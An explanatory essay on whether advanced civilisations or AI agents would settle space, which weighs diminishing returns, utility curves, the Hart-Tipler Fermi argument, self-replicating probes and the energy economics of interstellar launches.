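# Diminishing Returns to Resources and Whether Advanced Agents Would Settle Space

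## The question and the quantities behind it

A resource has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less than the one before. Economists apply the idea to fertiliser, wages and factory workers. It also applies to stars, which makes it relevant to whether an advanced agent would settle space. "Agent" here means anything that chooses actions to achieve goals, including a biological society, an artificial intelligence or a mixture of the two.

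In the simplest case, an agent controls one star, uses its energy, and must decide whether to send a machine to put a second star to use. The trip requires energy and takes decades at best. The second star may add a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the agent's goals. If the agent sends the machine, it then faces the same choice about each further star.

### Marginal return, utility and discounting

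The marginal return on a star is what one more star adds, given the stars the agent already has. Suppose an agent wants only to preserve an archive of its history, and each star system has a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys everything there. With one copy, the agent runs a 1% risk of losing the archive. If the disasters are independent, a copy at a second star cuts the risk to one in 10,000, and a copy at a third cuts it to one in a million. The second star removes almost one percentage point of risk, and the third removes about a hundredth of a point. The returns diminish steeply, though they never reach zero. For an agent that wants as many inhabited worlds as possible, however, the third star is worth as much as the second.

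Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent's goals. A gamble shows how utility differs from quantity. An agent can take either one star for certain or a coin toss that gives it two stars or none. Both options average one star. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to its stars is indifferent between them, while an agent with diminishing returns takes the sure star. Economists have formulas for how fast utility flattens, and the rate matters a great deal when there are billions of stars.

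An agent discounts when it values a later benefit less than the same benefit now. Hart (1975) calculates in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* that a trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years at a tenth of the speed of light. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit that arrives after 88 years is worth about 42% of the same benefit now. For a benefit that arrives after 650,000 years, the fraction has some 2,800 zeros after the decimal point. Such an agent might want Sirius but not care at all about the far side of the Galaxy. However, its colonists at Sirius would measure the delay to the next star from their own present, so discounting limits the resources the first agent will commit to distant stars but does not by itself stop settlement from spreading.

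### Machines that copy themselves

The machine sent to a second star may be able to build another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a constructor able to build any machine from a description can build a second constructor if it is given a description of itself. Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* applies this logic to spacecraft. A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed craft that copies itself using material at its destination. If every probe builds two more, the 38th generation numbers about 275 billion. The sender has to provide only the first probe, because the later ones are built with local rock and starlight.

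Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. Ellery (2022), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are Imminent*, nevertheless regards replication as the most economical way to explore the Galaxy, and points to 3D-printed electric motors as a step towards it. The advantage of replication depends on how many stars the sender wants to reach, and it is of little use to an agent that wants only one more. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that self-reproducing probes beat one-shot probes in searches that cover more than about 1,000 stars and extend beyond 100 light-years. They found self-reproducing probes to be the method of choice for programmes that last more than 10,000 years and cover more than a million stars.

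### How much there is to take

The usual measure of large holdings is the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II the whole output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. The agent in the opening decision is Type II if it captures all its starlight. The table uses figures from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts numbers on the levels and adds another for everything within physical reach.

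| Source of power | Kardashev type | Power (watts) | Multiple of the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | below I | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight that falls on Earth | I | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun | II | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| The Milky Way | III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| The reachable universe | IV (Ord's addition) | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 10²⁰ |

The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. At the rate in the table, humanity would need about a million years to use what the Sun emits in one second. A star's matter could yield far more energy than its light does. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter that falls into a black hole through an accretion disc releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. An agent that wants more energy can therefore try to get more from its own star before looking for another, if it can master the engineering.

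The Milky Way holds about 100 billion stars according to *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008) and about 200 billion according to *A Map of the Universe*. This twofold difference hardly matters for an argument about diminishing returns.

Beyond the Galaxy, cosmic expansion sets a limit. A craft that travels at speed *v* from today onwards covers a distance, measured on the present-day map of galaxies, of

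R = ∫ v dt / a(t),

where *a(t)* is the size of space relative to its size today. On the standard model of cosmology *a(t)* eventually grows exponentially, so each further year of travel crosses less of the map and the total stays finite however long the craft flies. At the speed of light Ord gets a radius of 16.5 billion light-years; *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) has 16.6. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

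The figure of 20 billion is uncertain. Ord calculated 17.5 billion and rounded up, using a galaxy density from Conselice and colleagues' *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z &lt; 8 and its Implications* (2016), where the total depends strongly on the smallest galaxy counted. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses a lower, rounder density, which would put only about 5 billion galaxies in the same volume. Travel speed affects the number of reachable galaxies far more. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a top speed of a tenth of light speed cuts the number to a thousandth, or some 20 million. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a craft may never leave the Milky Way.

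The limit also shrinks slowly with time. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of the total. The limit is tighter for an agent that wants something back from its settlements, even a message. Craft at nearly light speed can go only half the full radius if a reply is ever to reach home, and that smaller sphere holds about 2 billion galaxies. All of this assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord points out that under some alternatives the number of reachable galaxies would have no finite limit.

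### The argument of Hart and Tipler

The Fermi paradox is that civilisations have had time to cross the Galaxy, yet we see no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, according to Grist's *Are we alone in the universe because all the aliens went extinct*, asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch. Hart turned the question into an argument. He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, and asked how long a determined civilisation would need to get here.

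Hart imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, whose colonies send out expeditions of their own. At a tenth of light speed and without pauses between voyages, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages roughly double that, and Hart rounded up to 2 million years. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 times as long. If other civilisations were on their way but not yet here, the first of them must have set out within the last 2 million years, which Hart thought too much of a coincidence.

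In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes, which avoid the cost and fragility of living crews, as Ornstein (1982) observed in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Tipler assumes only present-day rockets, less advanced than Hart's, and still has the probes cover the Galaxy in under 300 million years. That is hundreds of times longer than Hart's fastest case but only 3% of the Galaxy's age. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives an intermediate figure of about 10 million years at a hundredth of light speed.

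Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Technological civilisations have arisen elsewhere in the Galaxy, some of them long before humanity.
2. At least one lasted long enough to build interstellar craft.
3. Such craft can reach other stars and found settlements, or build copies, that launch craft in turn.
4. A chain of launches can cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age.
5. A civilisation able to start the chain would want to start it, and its successors would want to carry it on.

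If all five premises hold, settlers or their machines should be here. They are not, so at least one premise is false. Hart and Tipler rejected the premise that other civilisations exist. Diminishing returns give a reason to doubt a different premise, that a civilisation able to expand would want to and would go on wanting to.

The silence may have another explanation, in which case it is not evidence about motives. Life or intelligence may be rare. Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued in their book *Rare Earth* (2000), described in Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis*, that complex life is uncommon. Ivliev's survey includes an argument by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that the biology is so uncertain that humanity could plausibly be alone or nearly so. Civilisations may be short-lived, though Hart found it hard to believe that all of 10,000 would destroy themselves. Robin Hanson's *The Great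 Filter* argues that the easier it was for life to get as far as humanity, the worse humanity's prospects probably are. Interstellar travel may also be infeasible. No one has shown that a probe can survive the crossing and keep copying itself without ruinous errors. If craft have a short range, settlement may spread but leave large regions empty, as Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998.

### Would an able civilisation want to?

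Hart argued that a lack of motive could explain why nobody has come to Earth only if it applied to every civilisation at every stage of its history after it learned to travel. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might not have. Even if the Vegans never changed, their temperament would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

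Kipping extends the demand to other galaxies. His model has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a self-propagating wave of probes, or of anything else that leaves no room for observers like us; how fast the wave travels; and when the first waves could begin. If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and none began before the universe was 7.3 billion years old, half of all galaxies would be overrun by today if one galaxy in 240,000 had started a wave. That fraction falls to one in a million if waves could begin at 4.5 billion years, and to one in a billion if they travel at close to light speed.

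The figures come from a model that assumes a civilisation never loses interest in expanding once it starts. The rate at which waves of expansion begin is the product of how often civilisations arise and the fraction of them that want to expand without end. An empty sky can show only that this product is small, so civilisations could be fairly common if few enough of them had that aim.

We have no direct evidence about how rare such goals are. A 1982 letter to Physics Today compared theorists of alien societies to Aristotle attempting physics, because they lacked data. That objection applies equally to Tipler's confidence that aliens would come and to anyone's confidence that they would stay at home. An argument from marginal returns requires less knowledge of alien goals. It takes a goal as given and works out how many stars would be worth settling for an agent with that goal. Since distances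 and energy requirements are the same for everyone, its conclusions can hold across many civilisations at once. A preference for contemplation could not explain so many cases, because it is particular to the civilisations that have it. Hart's standard is still hard to meet, because a single agent that values the billionth star as much as the second is enough to defeat the explanation.

The same disagreement has resurfaced over artificial intelligence. By Ivliev's account, the astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations which hand their decisions to rational AI would lose interest in large-scale expansion if prestige and romance drive it. Ivliev replies that expansion takes so few resources, and is so useful for insurance against disaster, scientific observation, and the preservation of life and knowledge, that at least some of these civilisations would pursue it. He expects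 between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. But insurance and preservation are the archive-keeper's goals, for which settling a second star provides most of the benefit and a third nearly all of the rest. They therefore justify a handful of outposts much better than a million.

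## What can diminish, and how fast

People arguing about diminishing returns often conflate three quantities: how much another unit of a resource adds to the agent's goal, how much output another unit of input yields, and how many resources it takes to get another unit. Any one of these can worsen while the other two stay the same. For example, the archive-keeper can stop after a few stars because another copy adds almost nothing to the archive's safety, though the next probe may take no more resources to build than the first and work just as well.

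### Utility, output and cost

Returns on the archive diminish only because each extra copy is less useful. A fourth copy adds almost no protection, however cheap it is. The cost of each copy may even fall, since Ivliev expects the marginal cost of a probe or an archive to drop dramatically once machines handle design, manufacture, launch and repair.

The extra output from each added resource can fall, for example, when an agent must find the best setting for a bank of on-off switches and knows no better method than trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the agent's computing power lets it handle only one more switch. Each extra computer therefore adds less to the number of switches the agent can handle, even if it values every switch equally and the price of computers stays the same.

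The effort needed to acquire each new resource can also rise on its own. If an agent wants as many inhabited worlds as possible and launches every ship from home, it will settle the nearest stars first. Each new world then requires a longer trip, even if all the worlds are equally valuable and productive. If the settled worlds launch the later ships, the trips need not get longer.

Falling utility gives the agent a reason to stop acquiring stars, whereas falling output can give it a reason to acquire more. The agent with the switches must double its computing power for every further switch, so if it cares enough about switches, it will want the energy of a second star, then of two more, then of four.

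### Utility curves for stars

Economists often describe falling utility with a family of curves that differ in a single number, the curvature η. For an agent with x stars,

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), or ln x when η = 1.

The formula sets the utility of one star at zero. Marginal utility is x^(−η), so each time holdings double, it stays the same at η = 0, halves at η = 1, and falls to a quarter at η = 2. The table shows what an agent with one star would gain from more.

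| Curvature η | Gain from 1 star to 2 | Gain from 1 to 1,000 | Gain from 1 to 10¹¹ | Second star's share of the gain to 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 999 | 10¹¹ | 1 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.83 | 61 | 632,000 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.69 | 6.9 | 25.3 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.99999999999 | 50% |

The units of utility are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. At η = 2, the utility of x stars is 1 − 1/x, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The second star therefore provides half of all the agent could ever gain beyond its first, and at 1,000 stars only a thousandth of that total is left to gain.

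Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, although each additional star eventually adds very little. Every doubling of the number of stars adds 0.69, whether from one to two or from 50 billion to 100 billion. Going from one star to the whole Milky Way takes about 36.5 doublings, which gives the 25.3 in the table. A reachable universe of 10²² stars would bring the total to 50.7, so an agent with this utility would gain as much from everything beyond the Galaxy as from the Galaxy itself.

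The curves also imply very different attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent with only one star can take a gamble that either wins it the whole Galaxy or halves its star's output. The linear agent accepts if its chance of winning is better than about one in 200 billion, while the logarithmic agent needs a chance of about 2.7%. The agent with η = 2 refuses even at a 50% chance, because half its star's output is worth slightly more to it than all the other stars in the Galaxy.

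### Vallstrom's stricter definition

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, wants a definition under which "diminishing" means eventually insignificant, and he uses it in an explanation of why we see no one. He starts from computer science, where a task is feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some power of its size, such as x² or x³. Trying every combination of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which outgrows every power and is therefore infeasible. Since roots are the inverses of powers, Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root:

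f has diminishing returns if, for every whole number n, some constant c makes f(x) ≤ c · x^(1/n) for all sufficiently large x.

The logarithm passes Vallstrom's test, but the square root fails because it outgrows the cube root. The ratio between them is x^(1/6), which rises without limit. An economist would still say that √x has diminishing returns, since the second star adds 0.41 and the last star in the Galaxy adds less than two millionths. In the family of curves above, a curve passes the test exactly when its curvature is 1 or more.

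He draws the line there mainly because of a theorem. If f has diminishing returns in his sense, and g grows no faster than some power x^k, then g(f(x)) also has diminishing returns. This is because f grows more slowly than every root, including the root of order kn, so f^k grows more slowly than the root of order n. An agent with logarithmic returns might try to compensate by doing extra work to multiply its results. If the work is feasible, it could turn ln x into (ln x)³, for example, but that still eventually falls below every root. The same strategy works with square-root returns, because squaring √x gives x, which restores constant returns.

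Vallstrom thinks the economists' definition is both too broad and too narrow. It requires only that marginal returns decrease, so x^0.99 qualifies, and so does x − e^(−x), whose marginal return falls towards 1 but never below it. An agent with that second curve would want its trillionth star about as much as its hundredth. The definition excludes ln x + sin x because its marginal return goes up and down, even though the function grows no faster than a logarithm over the long run. Vallstrom also offers alternative definitions to handle curves with sharp spikes, but they classify smooth curves like those in the table the same way.

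The stricter definition also has a weakness when applied to stars, because it depends only on what happens as x goes to infinity. An agent's choices depend on how the curve bends within the range it can reach, and the reachable universe holds at most about 10²³ stars. A curve that is linear up to 10²³ stars and flat afterwards passes Vallstrom's test, yet an agent with that curve would value every reachable star equally. Conversely, ln x + 10⁻⁴⁰x fails the test, although its linear part adds no more than 10⁻¹⁷ across the whole reachable universe.

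The definition also covers both bounded and unbounded goals. Vallstrom describes the returns from duplicating an attempt as logarithmic, but the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which cannot exceed 1. An agent that wants at least one success can therefore get as close as it likes to having everything it wants, while an agent with logarithmic utility never can, because its utility has no upper limit.

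### Income, resources and research

Vallstrom cites three kinds of evidence that returns are often logarithmic in practice, of which the studies of income are the strongest. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and collected 1.7 million answers. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above. An increase from $25,000 to $50,000 is therefore associated with the same gain in well-being as an increase from $100,000 to $200,000 (Medical Xpress, 2021).

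Earlier research had found that everyday happiness stopped rising with income at around $75,000. Killingsworth suspects that the yes-or-no questions in that research caused this plateau, since over 70% of the answers from the poorest group were at the top of the scale, which left richer people little room to score higher. His own sample was not representative of the population, though its income distribution closely matched the census.

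Comparisons between countries give similar results. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared 155 countries, with GDP per head from about $250 to $64,000, and found no satiation point. When people placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, the slope against log income was steeper in countries above $15,000 a head (0.67) than in those below (0.25). Satisfaction therefore rose, if anything, faster than the logarithm of income. They also note that whether marginal well-being diminishes depends on how one turns answers into numbers, which affects every study of this kind. The step from 4 to 5 on a ladder may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

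Killingsworth later studied the very rich in *Money and Happiness* (2024), which compares a large American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), average life satisfaction on a 7-point scale was just above 4 for people on $15,000 to $30,000, about 4.6 for those on around $100,000, and between 5.5 and 6 for those worth millions or billions. The larger gap at the top is consistent with satisfaction rising with the logarithm of income. If satisfaction kept rising at the rate seen between the two lower groups, it would reach the level of the wealthy at an income in the low millions of dollars a year. Such an income is plausible for many of them, although the figures are for their wealth, not their income.

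None of this shows that money causes the satisfaction. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) make this point in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions* about a 2023 paper, which found that happiness at the lower end of the distribution stopped rising significantly with income above $100,000. That paper compared different people at one time and controlled for nothing else, so it cannot show how a raise would affect anyone. The 2021 study controlled for age, gender, marriage and education, and most of the association remained, but other differences between rich and poor could still explain part of it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* also cautions that money alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap for most people.

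The evidence on national resource use supports Vallstrom less than it appears to. In *A good life for all within planetary boundaries*, O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues (2018) compared seven measures of environmental pressure, such as carbon emissions and material use, with eleven social outcomes in nearly 150 countries. Where they found a relationship, the best fit was generally a logarithm or a curve that levels off, and they conclude that many wealthy countries could use far fewer resources without worse outcomes. Equality was the exception and rose linearly with resource use.

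O'Neill and colleagues fitted only straight lines, logarithms and saturation curves, not square roots or other roots, so their results cannot show whether returns diminish in Vallstrom's sense or only in the economists' sense. Some of the outcomes also have a built-in ceiling, because no country can give more than 100% of its people electricity or sanitation.

The evidence on research fits his view worst. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their working paper (Bloom and colleagues, 2017) also reports declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine. It finds that research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

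Those figures measure ideas as percentage improvements, so a 1% rise in chip density counts the same in 1975 as in 2015, although it added far more transistors in 2015. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. If returns had been logarithmic, exponentially rising effort would have added about the same number of transistors each year. Instead, density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so density rose as roughly the fifth power of effort.

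Returns across the economy as a whole look more like a root function. Research effort grew at 4.3% a year, and the growth rate of productivity fell by less than half over the period. If productivity grew by about 1.5% a year on average, it rose roughly as the cube root of effort, which counts as diminishing returns by economists' definition but not by Vallstrom's. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not account for. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues reject it as a measure of innovation in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. The chip and crop figures do not depend on total factor productivity, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* adds complementary evidence from other papers.

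As research has become harder, societies have kept growth going by putting more people and money into it. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that the difficulty alone does not imply that growth will stop. An advanced agent that still wanted new discoveries might also respond by using more resources, and harder discoveries would then increase its demand for stars.

### From incomes to stars

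A thousandfold range of income covers only ten doublings. An agent with one star commands about 3 × 10¹³ times the power humanity uses today, which is 45 doublings, and the Milky Way adds another 36 or 37. A curve fitted to human incomes would have to hold across about eight times as many doublings as anyone has observed.

Small errors in the curve's shape grow large when it is extended that far. If a logarithm and a tenth root, x^(1/10), are scaled to agree at both ends of a thousandfold range, they never differ within it by more than 9% of the total rise, which a survey could easily miss. By 10¹¹ times the starting amount, the logarithm has risen 3.7 times as far as it did over the first thousandfold, and the tenth root 11.6 times as far. Only the logarithm meets Vallstrom's definition. The steeper slope among rich countries is weak evidence for the tenth root.

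The survey scales would reach their maximum long before then. If each doubling of income adds about a quarter of a point, as it does between the low and middle incomes in the 2024 figures, about five more doublings would bring the wealthy groups to 7, the top score. The scale could not record any gain after that, even if people felt better still.

A more basic problem is that these studies measure how resources affect one person. Suppose a star supports ten billion people who each rate their lives at 6 out of 7. If an agent settles a second star with ten billion more people at the same standard of living, average satisfaction stays at 6 and the number of satisfied people doubles. An agent that values the number of good lives therefore gets constant returns from stars, even though each citizen gets logarithmic returns from income. The same holds for an agent that values copies of itself, or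 of anything else, for their own sake rather than as insurance.

The human data would be relevant to an agent that shared all its stars among a fixed population whose satisfaction with income was like that of humans, as some biological societies might. But Vallstrom expects old societies to give way to artificial successors, whose goals need not involve anyone's satisfaction with an income.

### Bounded and unbounded value

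Moral philosophers face the same choice of curve when they ask how good a whole future would be. On a total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, 100 billion stars full of good lives are worth 100 billion times as much as one such star, and value has no upper bound. On a bounded view, further good lives bring the future's value closer to a limit it can never pass.

One argument for bounded utility comes from gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a gamble offers 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and an agent should give up any certain good to take the gamble. The most natural extension of expected utility theory to such gambles avoids this problem by requiring utility to be bounded. Logarithmic utility still has the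 problem, because the number of stars offered as a prize can grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

The other argument is common sense, which the philosopher William MacAskill thinks is the main reason people accept a bound. If so, he suggests, the bound is probably so low on a cosmic scale that a society that is excellent by common-sense standards and never leaves the solar system would already be more than halfway from zero to it. Settling all the other stars in the universe could then add less value than that society had already achieved.

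The remark is a judgement about intuitions, and someone could accept a bound but place it much higher. Suppose the value of x stars is B(1 − e^(−x/K)), where B is the limit and K sets how many stars it takes to get close to it. If K is one star, the solar system alone provides 63% of the limit. If K is 10²⁰ stars, the marginal value of a star falls by only one part in a billion between the first star in the Milky Way and the last, so an agent with this goal would treat the Galaxy almost exactly as would an agent that valued every star equally.

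## What a first settlement costs and pays back

An agent may want a second star and still leave it alone because the trip would take more resources than the star would return. Armstrong (2020), in *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*, explains why space is worth less than people often estimate by multiplying everything in an asteroid by today's prices. A few trillion tonnes of copper would be worth a huge sum at the current price, but bringing that much to Earth would lower the price. The size of a deposit is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should mine it. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of bringing back one more tonne, has to be lower than the cost of getting that tonne from the next-best source on Earth.

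Platinum is a good test because it is valuable enough to be worth shipping. *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (Hein, Matheson and Fries, 2018) models a single firm that brings asteroid platinum to Earth, where buyers take about 255 tonnes a year at around $40,000 a kilogram. Each extra tonne a year lowers the price by $500 to $600 a kilogram. If the drop is $500 and mines on Earth keep up their output, 40 tonnes a year from space would halve the price. The firm's revenue peaks at that amount, at about $820 million a year, so it would stop at 40 tonnes even if mining were free and the asteroid held a million tonnes more. If mines on Earth cut their output by half a kilogram for every kilogram from space, the firm would stop at 81 tonnes a year.

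The first asteroid miners could still get rich. *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) models what happens if the startup AstroForge succeeds at mining platinum-group metals from asteroids. It finds that the price eventually falls towards the much lower cost of asteroid mining, but only after all supply has moved off Earth. AstroForge lost contact with its first asteroid probe a few hours after launch, according to EBSCO. Its competitor Karman+ told S&P Global that it did not expect returning material to Earth to be viable at scale within ten years.

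A reply to Armstrong's post adds that most matter in space is low-grade and thinly spread, so collecting it would be worthwhile only with very cheap automated machinery. The same machinery could also mine low-grade ores on Earth. Space's advantage over Earth is the quantity of its resources, which matters only to an agent that is running out at home. Humanity could double its energy use about 14 times before it matched the sunlight that falls on Earth, and another 31 times before it matched the Sun's whole output, but an advanced agent may already have reached both levels.

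### What a probe takes to launch

In 2018 Carl Shulman calculated whether such an agent could profit from settling another star while staying at home. He used estimates from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) of the energy needed to launch self-replicating probes to other galaxies. The paper's designs also apply to a nearby star, which is an easier target.

The part that has to arrive is the replicator, the machine that builds copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They reason that an acorn weighing a gram can already build a tree from sunlight and soil. As an upper limit they take the 500 tonnes of Freitas's 1980 design. A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so it carries fuel only for braking. The fuel still dominates its mass, because

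launch mass / arrival mass = exp( artanh(v/c) / s ),

where *v* is the speed of the probe, *c* the speed of light, and *s* the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of *c*. For a fission rocket Armstrong and Sandberg put *s* at 0.0397, and for a fusion rocket at 0.0843. A fission-powered probe that travels at half the speed of light therefore needs about a million kilograms at launch for each kilogram that arrives. At a tenth of light speed it needs only 12.5. The table shows their three designs for a 30-gram replicator, with launch masses rounded up.

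| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass | Energy per probe | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 1.3 microseconds |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 2.4 microseconds |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ J | 8 nanoseconds |

"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the time the Sun would need to power the launch of two fusion probes to each of 760 million galaxies, if collectors caught a third of its light and the launcher wasted half the energy it received. With 500-tonne replicators, the same programme would take 11,400 years. The paper describes the efficiency of the rockets and its estimate of intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of the design. Dust is a greater danger inside a galaxy, where there is far more of it, although a slower probe can survive larger grains.

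### What a new star can send home

By Shulman's figures, a mission would use about a millionth of the solar energy that reaches Earth's surface in a year. A star like the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy each year as reaches Earth's surface. If the probe's descendants surrounded the target star with collectors, they could eventually harvest at least 10²⁵ times the energy used for the trip. But almost all of that energy would be light-years from the agent that launched the probe, so the agent's gain depends on what the settlement can send back.

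Information is the easiest product to send home. The settlement could run experiments, search for better designs or compose entertainment, then transmit the results at the speed of light. This suits any work that the agent can divide among many computers, because it frees the home star's energy for other uses. In *Potential Issues for Interplanetary and Interstellar Trade*, Hickman expects the distances to limit nearly all trade to intangible goods, that is, to information.

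Physical cargo is possible, but it has to be very valuable or travel very slowly. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, fusion releases 0.375% of the fuel's mass as energy, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. Accelerating that kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, more than fusing it would release. At a thousandth of light speed, the fuel would release about 7,500 times the energy needed to launch it, but the trip from Sirius would take 8,600 years. Shulman thinks patient agents might accept that. For faster shipments, he suggests antimatter, elements that are rare or hard to synthesise, and data stored on physical media.

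The agent could also move to the new star. This avoids the problem of sending energy back, and it becomes more attractive over billions of years as the Sun brightens and then fades. Some wealthy individuals might want to go much sooner, and would pay for a place with plentiful resources and few neighbours.

### How long the sender can wait

The main obstacle is the delay, which Shulman illustrates with discount factors. Each figure in the table is the fraction of a benefit's value left after the delay.

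| Yearly loss | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.905 | 0.606 | 0.368 | 0.0067 |
| 3% | 0.737 | 0.048 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| 7% | 0.484 | 0.0007 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻³² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.00003 | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻²²⁹ |

At a 3% annual discount rate, a benefit that arrives in 1,000 years keeps only 59 quadrillionths of its value. But a star's output exceeds the energy of a probe by a factor even larger than this reduction. Shulman concludes that a probe which travels at a tenth of light speed and arrives within decades would return comfortably more energy than it used, even after discounting at current interest rates. At a hundredth of light speed or less, he thinks the agent would need low rates or fast construction.

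He does not calculate the longest delay that would still pay. The following arithmetic is not his, but it uses the same approach. If the launch takes energy *C*, the new star emits *E* in a year, and the interest rate is *r*, one year of the star's output repays the launch when the delay is shorter than

T = ln(E/C) / ln(1 + r).

A 10 kg craft at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy. That is six minutes of humanity's present energy use, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's yearly output. The break-even delay is therefore about 1,430 years at 3% interest and 630 years at 7%. Sirius is about 8.6 light-years away, so the craft would take 86 years to get there, slightly less than Hart's 88, and a reply would take another nine.

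This first estimate leaves out the energy needed to brake the craft and the energy launchers waste. The replicator may also weigh far more than 10 kg, and a joule at the new star may be worth much less to the sender than a joule at home. The next table adds these factors one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Launch energy | Break-even at 3% | Break-even at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg craft, kinetic energy only | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ J | 1,430 years | 630 years |
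| Fission braking and a launcher that wastes half its energy | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ J | 1,330 years | 580 years |
| A 500-tonne replicator in place of 10 kg | 5.7 × 10²¹ J | 960 years | 420 years |
| Only a billionth of the star's output counts as a benefit | 5.7 × 10²¹ J | 260 years | 110 years |

The break-even delay depends on the logarithm of the launch cost, so making the launch ten times as expensive shortens the delay by only 78 years at 3%, or 34 years at 7%. Failures also raise the cost of each success. If 39 out of 40 probes were lost, each success would take 40 launches, and the break-even delay at 3% would fall by about 125 years.

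The time needed to build something useful on arrival matters more. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines could dismantle Mercury in 31 years and turn about half of it into solar collectors. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use each batch of collectors to power the next. If a probe could do the same at Sirius, the total delay would be about 130 years, and the venture would pay in every row of the table at 3% and in all but the last at 7%. But Freitas's probe needs 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. Adding that time brings the delay to about 630 years, and the 500-tonne replicator would then pay at 3% but not at 7%.

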